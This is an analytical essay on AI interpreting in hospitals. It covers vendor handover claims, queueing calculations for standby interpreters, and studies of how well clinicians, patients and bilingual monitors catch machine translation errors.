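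A summary is quicker to read than a transcript but riskier. It adds another step where software can make mistakes, and it removes the exact wording the interpreter would need to notice them. Both also leave out the speaker's tone of voice. LanguageLine gives the example of a caller who says that his father has hardly eaten and "seems a little tired". The machine translates the words correctly, but a person might realize from the caller's hesitation that his father is barely responding. An interpreter who joins later and reads the sentence can't hear that hesitation.

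The nurse is better placed than the interpreter to check the English column, since she knows what she said. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* tested Google Translate with speakers who watched the transcript of their own words and repeated any paragraph that was transcribed incorrectly. This raised the number of correctly interpreted paragraphs by 2.8% to 17.5%. Checking the transcript does not help with mistranslations, and it requires a nurse to read while she is looking after someone.

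It is probably safest to repeat the important facts aloud. The nurse reads the dose from the prescription rather than the screen, the interpreter puts it into Vietnamese, and the patient repeats it back. The patient restates any allergies and symptoms in the same way. A cold transfer may be less dangerous than it sounds because it forces some of this repetition. However, people tend to repeat what they were discussing last rather than the dose they settled five minutes earlier. Repetition can also distress patients, and one who has just described an assault to a machine may not be willing to describe it again.

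An interpreter who has been listening from the start avoids most of these problems, but this arrangement requires many more interpreters. If 300 machine sessions start every hour and each lasts 12 minutes, an average of 60 are under way at once, and each needs an interpreter listening. If interpreters join only when the machine hands over a session, and it hands over a tenth of them for 12 minutes each, an average of 6 interpreters are busy. Machine interpreting attracts buyers because they don't have to pay the other 54.

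### What vendors sell and what they have measured

Four products show the range of what American hospitals can buy.

| Product | How a person joins | Who takes the call | Evidence the vendor offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageLine Automated Interpreter | A user presses 0 or asks aloud, or the software decides | LanguageLine's interpreters | None in its announcement |
| GLOBO KAI | Through the app, when needed | Live interpreters | Staff comments from a pilot |
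| No Barrier | The patient or clinician asks | An interpreter on the same platform | Patients' preferences after a simulation |
| Boostlingo AI Interpreter | The user clicks a banner | The customer's own interpreters if free, then Boostlingo's | Surveys of managers and other buyers |

LanguageLine offers the most ways to start a handover, and its machine interpreter covers the fewest languages (10). The company promises access to more than 25,000 human interpreters without disrupting the conversation, but it doesn't say how long they take to join. Boostlingo's *Ask These Questions Before Choosing an AI Interpreting Solution* lists 23 languages for machine interpreting and more than 300 for human interpreting. It also reports that the company trains its interpreters to take over calls from the machine. This is sensible, since an interpreter who joins partway through will need to ask different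 questions than one who starts the call.

GLOBO piloted KAI, its AI interpreting product, from 1 January to 1 April 2025. According to GLOBO (2025), the sites were Affinia Healthcare (a community health centre in St Louis), a non-profit system with 16 hospitals in Illinois and Michigan, and a specialty hospital in Louisiana. Clinicians made a series of calls with Spanish-speaking patients, and evaluators judged the quality of the interpreting and whether the patients had understood. The company did not publish the number of calls, an error rate or any scores. GLOBO's chief executive, Dipak Patel, reports that Affinia began with the desk where walk-in patients register, and quotes a manager who found that patients moved through registration and the pharmacy "much faster". According to a product page on HealthLeaders, KAI can connect users to live interpreters, but the page gives no figure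 for how often anyone in the pilot did so. Patel calls AI interpreting a "proven, viable option". The pilot may well have gone smoothly, but a few comments from staff are not enough to show that it did.

The research involving No Barrier is more careful, but it compared AI and human interpreting as separate services, and nobody switched between them mid-conversation. Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026) describes a study in which 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients watched simulated postoperative consultations, some with AI interpreting and some with a human interpreter on video. *AI Medical Interpreter Findings in the NEJM Catalyst Study* (Abramovitch, 2026) identifies the AI as No Barrier's and the video service as Jeenie. Patients liked the AI for its speed and privacy in routine matters and preferred a person for sensitive or complex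 ones. Heldenberg writes that patient preference is the most common reason for a handover in practice, but gives no count, although No Barrier is now in more than 300 sites.

Boostlingo's evidence is mainly what buyers say they want. In its survey of healthcare leaders, 85% found AI acceptable for scheduling and billing if a human interpreter was available as backup. Boostlingo's *AI Interpreting in Healthcare 2026* (2026) lists a clear route to a human among the things that would build their trust. The promise of a human interpreter therefore helps to sell AI interpreting, whether or not anyone has checked how quickly the interpreter joins the session.

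None of the four companies appears to have published the share of its machine sessions that go to a human, how long people wait after asking, how many give up, or whether any patient came to harm during or after a switch. There seems to be no independent study of this either. Boostlingo's call log separates the sessions that rolled over to a human, so at least the first figure should be easy to produce. But a rate of 2%, for example, could mean that the machine interprets well, that users cannot find the button, or that they do not notice the machine's errors.

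### How vendors measure the wait

Connection times published by vendors of human interpreting are the nearest thing to evidence on how long a handover might take. AMN reports an average of under 15 seconds across more than 81,000 calls a month. Boostlingo (2026), another vendor, surveyed more than 370 people in health care, language services and other fields, and found that 52.1% of on-demand remote sessions connected in under a minute. Half the respondents had been in an encounter where someone needed an interpreter and did not get one.

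The usual measure, average speed of answer, counts only answered calls, as AMN itself points out. Suppose 100 nurses call, 80 reach an interpreter after 10 seconds, and 20 give up after three minutes, leaving a fifth of the patients without an interpreter. The average speed of answer is 10 seconds. It would be 44 seconds if it included the waits of the nurses who gave up.

AMN recommends a better measure, the share of all requests, including abandoned ones, that connect within a set time. It promises 90% within 30 seconds and reports achieving 95%. AMN is not quite consistent about what "abandoned" means. In one passage it means that the system cancelled a request that had waited too long, and in another that the clinician or patient hung up. A hospital comparing two suppliers needs each to count both kinds of abandoned request.

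AMN Healthcare's *Restoring Quality in Language Services* (2026) offers a good example of a figure that means nothing without a definition. It describes a health system that went back to AMN after a cheaper supplier had let it down, and cites a "97% OPI rollover rate" (OPI is over-the-phone interpreting) as a sign of reliable connections. The number could describe several quite different situations:

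- Of every 100 calls that the first interpreter missed, 97 reached another one. If only 100 calls in 1,000 needed rescuing, 3 went unanswered, which would be excellent.
- Of every 100 phone calls, 97 had to roll over because the first choice did not answer. Out of 1,000 calls, 970 failed at the first attempt, which would be dreadful.
- Of every 100 video calls that failed, 97 continued by phone. This would be good news about the phones and leave open how often the video failed.

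AMN presumably means something like the first, since it presents the figure as a success. But readers can't tell from the figure how many patients went without an interpreter. Session length is similarly hard to interpret. That case study cites video sessions settling at 14.3 minutes as a sign that interpreters had enough time, while another, by AMN Healthcare (2026), lists shorter sessions among the benefits.

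The measured wait for an interpreter also depends on when timing starts. Primary care clinicians interviewed for *Language Concordance and Interpreter Use for Spanish-Preferring Patients* estimated that setting up a remote interpreter took three to five minutes of a visit scheduled for 15 to 20. They had to find a tablet, type in the patient's details and cope with poor Wi-Fi. A supplier that starts timing when the call reaches its system would leave out these minutes. Machine interpreting could shorten the setup, because the device is already in the room and switched on when the nurse asks for a person.

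Ease of access affects whether clinicians use interpreters. Nurses and doctors in *Long Overdue*, a study of interpreter phones on hospital wards, felt that delays in connecting made them less likely to use remote interpreters afterwards. *Strategies to Increase Professional Interpreting in Clinical Settings*, a systematic review, includes a children's hospital that put a one-touch interpreter phone at every bed, trained its staff and added reminders to the record system. The share of families who reported always having a professional interpreter rose from 53.3% to 71.8%. In a paediatric emergency department that went from one video device to three, trained its staff and added a standard question about language at check-in, the figure stayed at 54%. The two hospitals differed in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a one-touch phone at each bed seems more promising than extra devices kept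 away from the bedside.

Public bodies can publish waits as well. New York City's *311 Interpreter Wait Time* gives the waits of callers who ask for an interpreter on the city's 311 information line. QNS (2025), a local news outlet, reports waits of 32 seconds for Mandarin and 36 for Cantonese, but describes them as times to reach the language prompts, which may not be the same as reaching a person. The National Quality Forum's *Patient wait time to receive interpreter servcies* shows that a national measure for American health care has at least been considered.

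### Why a small increase in handovers can swamp the interpreters

The wait for a human interpreter depends on how many interpreters are on duty and how many calls the machine sends them, so connection times for human services do not apply to machine interpreting. Call centres calculate this wait with the Erlang C formula, which AMN says it uses to plan its shifts.

Let A be the average number of interpreters the calls keep busy, which is the number of calls per hour times the length of a call in hours. Let N be the number on duty and T the length of a call. The formula gives the chance that a caller has to wait:

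C = B ÷ (S + B)

where B = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

and S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

Here N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. The average wait across all callers, including those who get through at once, is then

W = C × T ÷ (N − A)

For example, a hospital group might run 300 machine sessions an hour and pass 10% of them to a human interpreter for 12 minutes each. That makes 30 calls an hour, each lasting a fifth of an hour, so A is 6. With 8 interpreters, B is about 167 and S about 300, so C, the share of callers who have to wait, is 0.36. The average wait across all callers is 0.36 × 12 ÷ 2, or about 2 minutes. Most callers get through immediately, and the other 36% wait 6 minutes on average.

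| Sessions handed over | Length of call | Interpreters | Average wait | Answered within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8 | about 2 minutes | 67% |
| 13% | 12 minutes | 8 | about 55 minutes | 9% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 10 | about 18 seconds | 91% |
| 13% | 12 minutes | 10 | about 2 minutes | 67% |
| 10% | 14 minutes | 8 | about 9 minutes | 39% |

When the share of sessions passed to an interpreter rises from 10% to 13%, 300 sessions an hour produce nine more calls, and the wait grows from 2 minutes to 55. At 13%, the calls occupy 7.8 of the 8 interpreters on average, which leaves almost no slack to clear the queue after a busy spell. Two more interpreters solve the problem, but cutting the group from 10 to 8 because the machine had taken over the routine calls would bring it back. A hospital could also easily move from 10% to 13% by making its alarms slightly more sensitive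 or adding a language that the machine handles badly, without anyone thinking of it as a staffing decision.

As the last row shows, if the interpreter spends two extra minutes per call on the briefing, to find out what the machine said and check the dose, the wait for everyone else more than quadruples. The checking is still worth doing, but the hospital needs enough interpreters to cover it. Twelve minutes per call may also be too short. Calls averaged 14 minutes in *Remote interpreting in primary care settings*, a German trial of interpreting for family doctors. In *Enhancing patient safety through the quality assured use of a low-tech video*, an Austrian trial, they averaged 10 to 11 minutes in outpatient and emergency departments and 18 minutes overall. An interpreter who takes over halfway through may need less time, or more if the first half has to be repeated.

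The formula assumes that calls keep coming at the same average rate long enough for the queue to settle into a steady state. Reaching the 55-minute average would take days of unbroken demand, so waits in a single busy hour would be shorter. The formula also assumes that calls arrive independently and at random, that their lengths vary randomly around the average (in an exponential distribution), and that nobody hangs up. Real callers would hang up long before 55 minutes, which would shorten the queue and make the average speed of answer look much better than the service was.

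Other assumptions make the results too optimistic. The formula treats the 8 interpreters as interchangeable, but a Spanish interpreter cannot take a Vietnamese call. If half the calls are in each language and 4 interpreters speak each one, the average wait rises from about 2 minutes to about 6, even though the total work and staff are unchanged. The formula also assumes that calls arrive independently, which they don't when the machine breaks down. If all 300 sessions an hour suddenly needed a person, 8 interpreters could handle 40 of them. Human services have outages too. AMN describes how Texas Children's Hospital lost a supplier without warning and needed an estimated 150,000 extra minutes of phone interpreting a month. AMN says it responded within 15 minutes, but it could draw on a national workforce, unlike a hospital that relies on its own staff.

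### When nobody answers

Contra Costa Health, one of the three public hospital systems that owned the interpreter network in 2006, shows how a well-organised rollover can still end. It says it has a video interpreting unit at every bedside in its hospital and in every examination room in its health centres. Under Contra Costa Health Services policy, staff who are not certified as bilingual are to use the network by video or phone, or a contract interpreter. The network's interpreters have had at least 40 hours of training and have passed tests of both language and interpreting.

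The system has difficulties at night and with rare languages, for which even its outside supplier, LanguageLine, has sometimes had no interpreter. Haynes found that the system has to support more than a dozen languages, including Khmu, which is spoken mainly in Laos, and Mayan. Mayan is a family of about thirty languages, so an interpreter of one may not understand a speaker of another. Staff also told her of dropped calls, outdated equipment and poor connections.

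All of this happened with human interpreting. Contra Costa is trying out AI for drafts of written translations, and Haynes does not report it using machines to interpret for patients. But a machine interpreter would have the same people as backup. If it began to fail at three in the morning with a woman in labour who spoke Khmu, the nurse could press the button and the call would pass from the staff interpreters to the network and then to the vendor, after which there would be no one else to try.

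A supplier may list a language but have no interpreter available when a hospital calls. LanguageLine advertises more than 240 languages, but Haynes notes that vendors typically count any language in which they have some coverage, including rare ones with long waits. If a supplier has one Khmu interpreter who works eight hours a day, two thirds of calls spread evenly around the clock will go unanswered. The supplier can still truthfully list Khmu, and the missed calls will not affect its average speed of answer, which includes only answered calls. A hospital should ask for the hours of cover in each language its patients speak, and place a few test calls at night.

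Clinicians interviewed for *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* described using Google Translate in emergencies when no interpreter was immediately available or the phone or video was too poor to use. The session then passes from the human service to the machine, and trying to hand it back would run into the same problem. The platform could at least check whether an interpreter is on duty before the machine starts. If nobody is, a routine appointment can wait until morning. In an emergency, the nurse would know from the start to keep her questions short, confirm what she can by pointing and showing, and have someone else keep calling for an interpreter.

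## Whether clinicians, patients and monitors catch machine errors

Unless the software raises an alarm, a handover begins when a person notices something is wrong. This helps only if they notice in time and then act. Suppose a clinic's machine makes 50 serious errors in a month and the nurses notice 30 of them. They notice 10 of those only after the patient has gone home, and let another 5 pass because the waiting room is full or the patient seems to have understood anyway. The nurses have stopped 15 of the 50 errors, or 30%.

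An overseer's hit rate is the share of serious errors she flags, and her false alarm rate is the share of acceptable output she flags. Neither rate alone shows much about how well she notices errors, since a nurse who stopped the machine after every sentence would have a perfect hit rate. Most experiments test only whether people notice errors. Participants judge written sentences at their own pace, so they probably catch more errors than they would in a live conversation.

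People can also notice an error and carry on. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post, recounts two traffic stops in which American police officers relied on Google Translate. In Kansas in 2017, a trooper wanted to ask whether he could search a car, but the Spanish was closer to asking whether he could find it. Translating it back into English gives "Can I find the car?", so a quick check might have warned him. In Pennsylvania a year later, the app translated a driver's spoken answer as something about "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper could hardly have missed that error, yet he still used the app to get consent for a search, although he had professionally translated consent forms in his car. Courts threw out the evidence in both cases. We can't tell from two cases how often this happens,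 but both involved real conversations.

### Clinicians who know only their own language

The closest test of whether clinicians catch machine errors is already dated. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, recruited 65 doctors who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 English sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, each with Google Translate's Chinese version. The doctors decided whether they would hand the Chinese to a patient and rated their confidence. They did this first without help, then again for the same sentences with one of two aids. 35 of them saw a back-translation, and 30 saw an assessment by quality estimation software of how much of the meaning the Chinese had kept.

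Three bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate and rated the clinical risk of each one. For a bad translation, the right decision was to withhold it. The paper gives results for seven sentences:

| What the sentence was about | Risk from the translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
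| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Not drinking or driving on a strong painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Nine translations in the study carried at least a moderate risk. On the six included in the table, the doctors with back-translations were right 87% of the time on average, compared with 46% for those with quality estimation. The quality estimation software's ratings explain much of the gap. It gave only two of the nine risky translations its lowest rating, which meant that significant parts of the meaning were missing. It rated five as keeping most of the meaning and two as fully consistent with the English. Doctors who trusted these ratings would have handed over most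 of the risky translations.

Back-translation did less well across all 28 sentences. Mehandru and colleagues also calculated a score that rewards confident right decisions and penalises confident wrong ones. It rose from 11.2 to 19.6 in the quality estimation group, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 in the back-translation group. Quality estimation helped doctors to accept good translations, while back-translation helped them to reject bad ones. A hospital worried about harm should care more about rejecting bad translations, though a doctor who rejects many good ones will soon lose patience with the tool. But only 31% of the doctors who had a back-translation of the warning against ibuprofen and aspirin made the right decision about it, presumably because the English looked fine.

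These hit rates would probably be lower in everyday work, even for written translations. Nearly half the translations in the experiment were inadequate because the researchers chose sentences that machines translate poorly, and people look harder when they keep finding mistakes. The researchers cite earlier work on Google Translate in which 2% of Spanish sentences and 8% of Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. The doctors also had no patient in front of them, and they checked only their own side of the communication.

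In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) included a clear comparison with people who had no help, which the 2023 experiment lacks. They tested 72 people in the United States who spoke English and little or no Spanish. Participants read 20 pieces of English guidance on COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it. Ten translations were safe and ten were not, mostly because of critical errors that researchers had planted. Participants decided once without help and again with one of four kinds of help.

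| Help | Unsafe translations caught | Safe translations wrongly held back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 27% |
| Suspect words highlighted in the Spanish | 55% | 25% |
| Written assessment by a language model | 68% | 29% |
| Back-translation | 62% | 20% |
| Table of questions and answers | 69% | 15% |

Unaided, people caught only half the unsafe translations. Highlighting barely helped, since it marked words that the participants could not read. A table of factual questions about the English text helped most. Software answers each question twice, from the original and from the back-translation, and shows the answers side by side, coloured by whether they match. A reader can then see that one text mentions mild symptoms and the other severe ones without comparing two long sentences. Even so, people with the table let through almost a third of the unsafe translations.

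Back-translation also led some people to reverse correct decisions. Before seeing it, its 18 users had caught 91 unsafe translations and accepted 89. Afterwards they caught 37 of the 89 but accepted 16 of the 91, a net gain of 21. Translating back into English may have hidden some of those errors, as in early work cited by *INVAR-Agri*, where a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back perfectly. The paper also describes a study of 52 users who became more confident when they saw back-translations, although their translations got no better.

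A back-translation can also make a good translation look bad. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a review in which back-translations from some non-European languages kept only 36% to 76% of the original meaning. The figures do not show whether the rest was lost in the translation or the back-translation, and a doctor who sees only the English cannot tell either.

As with automatic alarms, most flags would be false if errors were as rare as in the Spanish discharge instructions. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 sentences are harmful and a clinician with back-translations performs like the participants in Ki and colleagues' study. She would catch about 12 harmful sentences and wrongly flag about 190 harmless ones, so only about one flag in sixteen would be correct. Software that automatically compares the back-translation with the original has a similar problem. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors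 in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, an automatic check flagged a fifth of the passages in a sample with many errors. It caught 67% of the major errors, but only 23% of the flagged passages contained a major error.

These checks are harder to use in conversation because they take time. The median participant in the COVID-19 experiment took 15 minutes to make 40 decisions and answer some survey questions, or at most about 22 seconds per decision. At that rate, checking 100 utterances would add about 37 minutes to a consultation. In live work, back-translation is probably best used to check only doses and instructions, but the clinician would then miss an error in a sentence she thought unimportant.

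### Patients, and anyone else who only hears the result

A patient receives the translation instead of sending it, so he has even less information to judge it by. The closest evidence comes from *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington tried to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. They read four of her messages in Spanish, each with an English translation. After each message, they judged the translation and chose which of two pictures matched the place she described. The second and third translations contained errors.

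Some errors only made the English awkward, such as "bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument. Others made the message fit the wrong photograph. In one message, the woman said she had stepped on letters from many languages, which matched a photograph of a decorated floor. The English version was an instruction to write letters, which matched a photograph of a wall covered with handwritten notes.

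The 36 visitors with good Spanish recognised every type of error, and misleading errors did not worsen their choices. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but missed changes of meaning. A hospital employee who knows a little Vietnamese may likewise miss such changes when monitoring a machine. The 63 who knew no Spanish rated faulty translations about as highly as correct ones, even when the English was odd, though the group was so small that the experiment could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart. Their choices did get worse when the translation was misleading.

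Visitors were about as confident in their choices when the translation was wrong as when it was right. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who knew no Spanish relied on the translations because they had no way to check them and nothing else to go on, not because they thought them correct. After losing points to a misleading translation, visitors were more likely to compare the translation with the Spanish, but this did not help those who could not read Spanish well. The researchers told visitors after each choice whether it was right, whereas a patient who takes the wrong dose may not find out for days, if at all.

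Hearing a machine speak in a clinic is very different from reading a message in a museum. A patient cannot reread what he hears, and he may be in pain or afraid. But he knows his own history, whereas the museum visitors could not know a fictional stranger's. If the machine tells him to stop taking tablets he has never taken, he will probably object. Knowing his history does not help him catch a wrong dose of a medicine he is about to start.

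When the patient speaks, clinicians are in the same position as the museum visitors. A nurse who knows only English can check a back-translation of her own words, but she receives a Vietnamese-speaking patient's words already translated into English. A back-translation of those words would be in Vietnamese, so only the patient could check it. For this reason, Ki and colleagues say that back-translation would not suit the recipient of a translation. A product that shows back-translations only to the nurse therefore leaves the translation of the patient's account of his symptoms unchecked.

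### Bilingual monitors and live correction

Someone who knows both languages can compare what the nurse said with what the patient heard, but this is hard to do while both keep talking. Experiments on live subtitles give some idea of how hard, although subtitles, unlike speech, stay on the screen for a few seconds.

*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) reports a study of live captioning for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Sixty German speakers, mostly computer science students, worked in groups of three to correct automatic captions for a ten-minute German science video. Despite the paper's title, they did not translate between languages. The captions appeared word by word in a shared document, at about 135 words a minute.

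Working in threes, the groups cut the average word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%, removing about a third of the errors (from roughly 128 to 86 in a text of 1,381 words). Some groups corrected the captions as they appeared, while others included editors who heard the sound 10 or 20 seconds late, which should have given them more time to proofread. The delays made no measurable difference, but with only five groups for each arrangement, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

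Editing took so much effort that many editors lost track of the content. They rated their workload at 44 on a 100-point scale, compared with 13 for people who only watched the video. They answered an average of 4 questions about the content correctly, compared with 5.5 for the viewers, and 33 editors said they could not follow it at all. This would be a serious weakness in a clinic, where a monitor needs to follow the consultation to know which errors matter and may miss a reversed instruction while correcting a misspelt name.

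The word error rate counts a missing article the same as a wrong number, so it doesn't show how many serious errors the students caught. They may well have concentrated on the mistakes that mattered most. Their job was easier than monitoring machine interpreting, because they worked in one language and could correct words on the page without interrupting a conversation.

Researchers at the University of Surrey and their partners studied a harder task, in which people translate and correct at the same time. In interlingual respeaking, a language professional listens to a speaker and speaks the translation into speech recognition software, which turns it into subtitles. The respeaker also dictates the punctuation, watches the screen for mistakes and corrects them while the speech continues. Korybski and Davitti, who study these corrections, consider editing while respeaking an ability that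 only humans seem to have so far.

Davitti, Sandrelli and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Multilingual Access Through Respeaking Technology*, report tests of 51 language professionals, each with at least 2,000 hours' experience. They worked between English and French, Italian or Spanish. After a 25-hour online course, each respoke three recordings: a fast speech, a mixture of planned and unplanned speech, and a conversation with several speakers. The researchers scored the 153 performances with the formula

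accuracy = (N − T − R) ÷ N × 100

where N is the number of words in the subtitles, T the penalty for translation errors and R the penalty for recognition errors. A minor error costs 0.25, a major one 0.5 and a critical one 1. Critical errors are those that give viewers false information they cannot easily recognise as false.

The average score was 95.37%, compared with a benchmark of 98% for respeaking in a single language. This means a penalty of 4.63 for every 100 words, equal to about 18 minor errors or between four and five critical ones. The fast speech, at around 140 words a minute, had the lowest average, 94.76%. Omissions lowered the scores most. The scores reflect the errors left after the respeakers had made whatever corrections they could, but do not separate errors they failed to notice from those they had no time to fix. *Investigating cognitive and interpersonal factors in hybrid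 human-AI practices*, a later article on the same tests, quotes a participant who decided to aim for the gist because "I was struggling to edit".

The accuracy formula also leaves out delay. *Interlingual respeaking and simultaneous interpreting in a conference setting* cites studies in which respeakers stayed up to 20 words behind people speaking at up to 180 words a minute, a lag of almost seven seconds at that speed. Subtitlers can hold text back to correct it, but the audience then waits longer. In a clinic, a patient could answer a question the machine mistranslated within those seven seconds.

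A small Italian experiment suggests that an extra person can improve live subtitles. *Testing quality of different live subtitling methods* (2025) compared five ways of turning three short Spanish speeches into Italian subtitles, using the same formula. Speech recognition and Google Translate alone scored 95.4%. When a student interpreted and software turned her Italian into subtitles, the score was 97.2%. When another student listened to the interpreter and respoke her words for the software, the score rose to 98.6%, halving the penalty from 2.8 to 1.4 per 100 words. This was the only average above the 98% threshold for acceptable subtitles. But the result depends on one interpreter and one respeaker working on just over eight minutes of speech. The respeaker was also part of the chain, so she could fix a sentence before the audience saw it, which a monitor listening to a machine's voice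 cannot do.

### Would trained interpreters do better?

Supporters of live monitoring could fairly object that students' results in correcting captions are weak evidence of how professional interpreters would perform. Interpreters know both languages well, are practised at listening under pressure and can often tell from the context that a sentence must be wrong. The museum experiment supports part of this argument, since only the visitors with good Spanish noticed that the meaning had changed. An interpreter will almost certainly catch more mistranslations than a nurse who knows only one of the languages.

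It is less certain whether interpreting skill makes someone a good monitor. About 53% of the Surrey participants had worked as simultaneous interpreters, yet the group still fell short of the single-language benchmark. They were new to respeaking, so more practice might have closed some of the gap. People with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while processing something else, tended to score higher. People who described themselves as more conscientious scored lower. The researchers suggest that perfectionists may get stuck on details while the speech continues. Careful translators might therefore be poorly suited to live monitoring, though the finding comes from one group of 51 people at an early stage of learning.

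Even experts reading without time pressure may disagree about what counts as an error. In *Exploring the Correlation between Human and Machine Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Wang and Fantinuoli (2024) asked nine professional interpreters and nine other bilinguals to rate the accuracy of human and machine interpreting from English into Spanish. The raters read transcripts without knowing which were from humans and which were from machines. Their agreement was barely better than chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.096).

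That figure probably makes the disagreement look worse than it was. Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 and a 5 on a six-point scale as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 6. The figure also pools both groups of raters, so interpreters may have agreed better among themselves. And raters who disagree over whether a passage should get a 4 or a 5 may still agree that "fifty milligrams" is wrong when the doctor said fifteen. Still, a hospital that wants to measure its monitors has to decide beforehand which errors they should stop. Otherwise a monitor could seem to have a low hit rate only because she and the assessor disagree about which errors are serious enough to stop.

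### Automation bias and fading attention

Skill does not protect people from trusting a machine too much. In the classic experiment on automation bias, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some students had a reliable but imperfect computer that alerted them to events they needed to respond to. When the computer failed to give an alert, these students missed 41% of the events, while students without a computer missed 3% of the same events. Both groups could see the gauges clearly.

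Translation experiments show some signs of the same behaviour. In Ki and colleagues' study, people who read a language model's assessment of the translation switched from a right decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 7% for people who saw a back-translation. The assessment gave readers a judgement they could adopt, whereas readers with a back-translation had to compare two texts themselves. Fluent wording can also lead people to accept a translation. *INVAR-Agri* cites a pilot study in which users trusted fluent but wrong translations more than clumsy ones.

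Attention also fades when nothing happens. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In experiments published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The task was far duller than a medical consultation, and most consultations last less than half an hour. The risk is greater for someone who monitors one consultation after another, or a whole day of conference speeches.

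The Surrey researchers tested sustained attention by having participants press a key for every number they saw except 3, a task that catches people who have stopped paying attention. Scores did not predict how accurately participants respoke, and they did not improve after the course. Fading attention may still be a problem for monitors. Respeakers talk all the time, so they can hardly drift off without stopping work, but a silent monitor waiting for a rare mistake is more like Mackworth's volunteers.

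Better machines will probably make it harder for monitors to stay alert. Captions with 128 errors in ten minutes kept the German students busy. If a machine makes one serious error in three hours, its monitor may hear dozens of fluent, correct conversations before that error, each giving her more reason to relax. Hospitals could rotate monitors every half-hour and regularly test them on recordings with known errors, but both measures would make monitoring even more expensive.

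### What a second overseer adds

How many errors several imperfect overseers catch between them depends on whether they miss the same ones. Suppose that two overseers each catch 30% of the clinic's 50 serious errors.

If they catch errors independently, each error has a 70% chance of getting past the first person and a 70% chance of getting past the second. The number missed is

50 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24.5

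If the two overseers notice exactly the same errors, the clinic still misses 35. In the best case, they never notice the same one, and the clinic misses 20. In this invented example, the second overseer therefore catches between 0 and 15 errors that the first misses.

A nurse and a patient who know one language each are probably near the bad end of that range. They would both notice the bear and the suitcase but miss a fluent sentence that turns a heavy head into a swollen one. Two software aids can also miss the same errors. The question-and-answer table takes its second set of answers from a back-translation, so if the back-translation has repaired an error, neither aid will show it.

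A clinic gains more by pairing overseers who have different information. The nurse can read the English transcript and catch a misheard dose, while a bilingual monitor listens for mistranslations. But each may pay less attention because the other is there. The calculation depends on each still catching 30% of errors, which the clinic would have to check.

### The experiment that is missing

There appears to be no published study of how many serious errors a live monitor or a standby interpreter stops during machine interpreting. Researchers could measure this in simulated consultations, where real clinicians use a commercial product to talk to actors playing patients who speak only Vietnamese, for example. The researchers would add planted errors to the machine's own, because serious errors may otherwise be too rare to count. Bilingual clinicians and interpreters would use the original audio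 to agree on a list of the serious errors, including errors in how the machine interpreted the patient's words.

The researchers would then randomly assign the consultations to different forms of oversight:

- a clinician alone
- a clinician with back-translation
- a clinician who can call a standby interpreter
- a qualified interpreter who listens throughout and can interrupt

The researchers would record when each error occurred, when someone noticed it and when a correction reached the person who had been misled. An error would count as stopped only if the correction came before that person acted on it. At the end, the actor would state what dose he would take and when, using only what he had heard. They would also count unnecessary interruptions.

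The standby arrangement needs a separate calculation because it depends on several steps. If clinicians notice 40% of serious errors and call an interpreter for three-quarters of those, and the interpreter finds and corrects two-thirds of the errors they are called about, the arrangement corrects 20% of all serious errors. These figures are only an example, since no one has measured any of them in live machine interpreting.

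Such a study would need roughly 80 serious errors for each form of oversight to estimate a hit rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, and more if a few monitors see most of the errors. Researchers should also spread the errors thinly over sessions of several hours, to match how rarely a good machine makes them, because a monitor who hears a mistake every two minutes will stay more alert than she would at work.

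A hospital that keeps recordings with patients' consent could try a smaller version now. It could play old machine sessions to its own interpreters at normal speed, without a pause button, and ask them to press a key whenever they would have stepped in. This test would still leave out the awkwardness of interrupting a doctor, but it would measure what share of errors the hospital's intended monitors catch, how often they raise false alarms and how long they take to respond.

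## Whether interpreters catch errors in live AI prompts

An interpreter who uses live AI prompts has to follow every sentence because she is still doing the interpreting, whereas a monitor who only listens may let her attention drift. The interpreter hears the speaker, knows both languages and chooses the words the audience hears. Prompts therefore seem to be the safest way to use the software, since a machine error reaches the audience only if the interpreter repeats it.

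Suppose a speaker at a medical conference recommends fifteen milligrams of a drug and the interpreter's screen shows "50 mg". She may:

- correct the error by trusting her ear and saying "fifteen"
- repeat it and say "fifty"
- say "fifteen" but miss the speaker's next sentence, because she was busy comparing the screen with what she had heard

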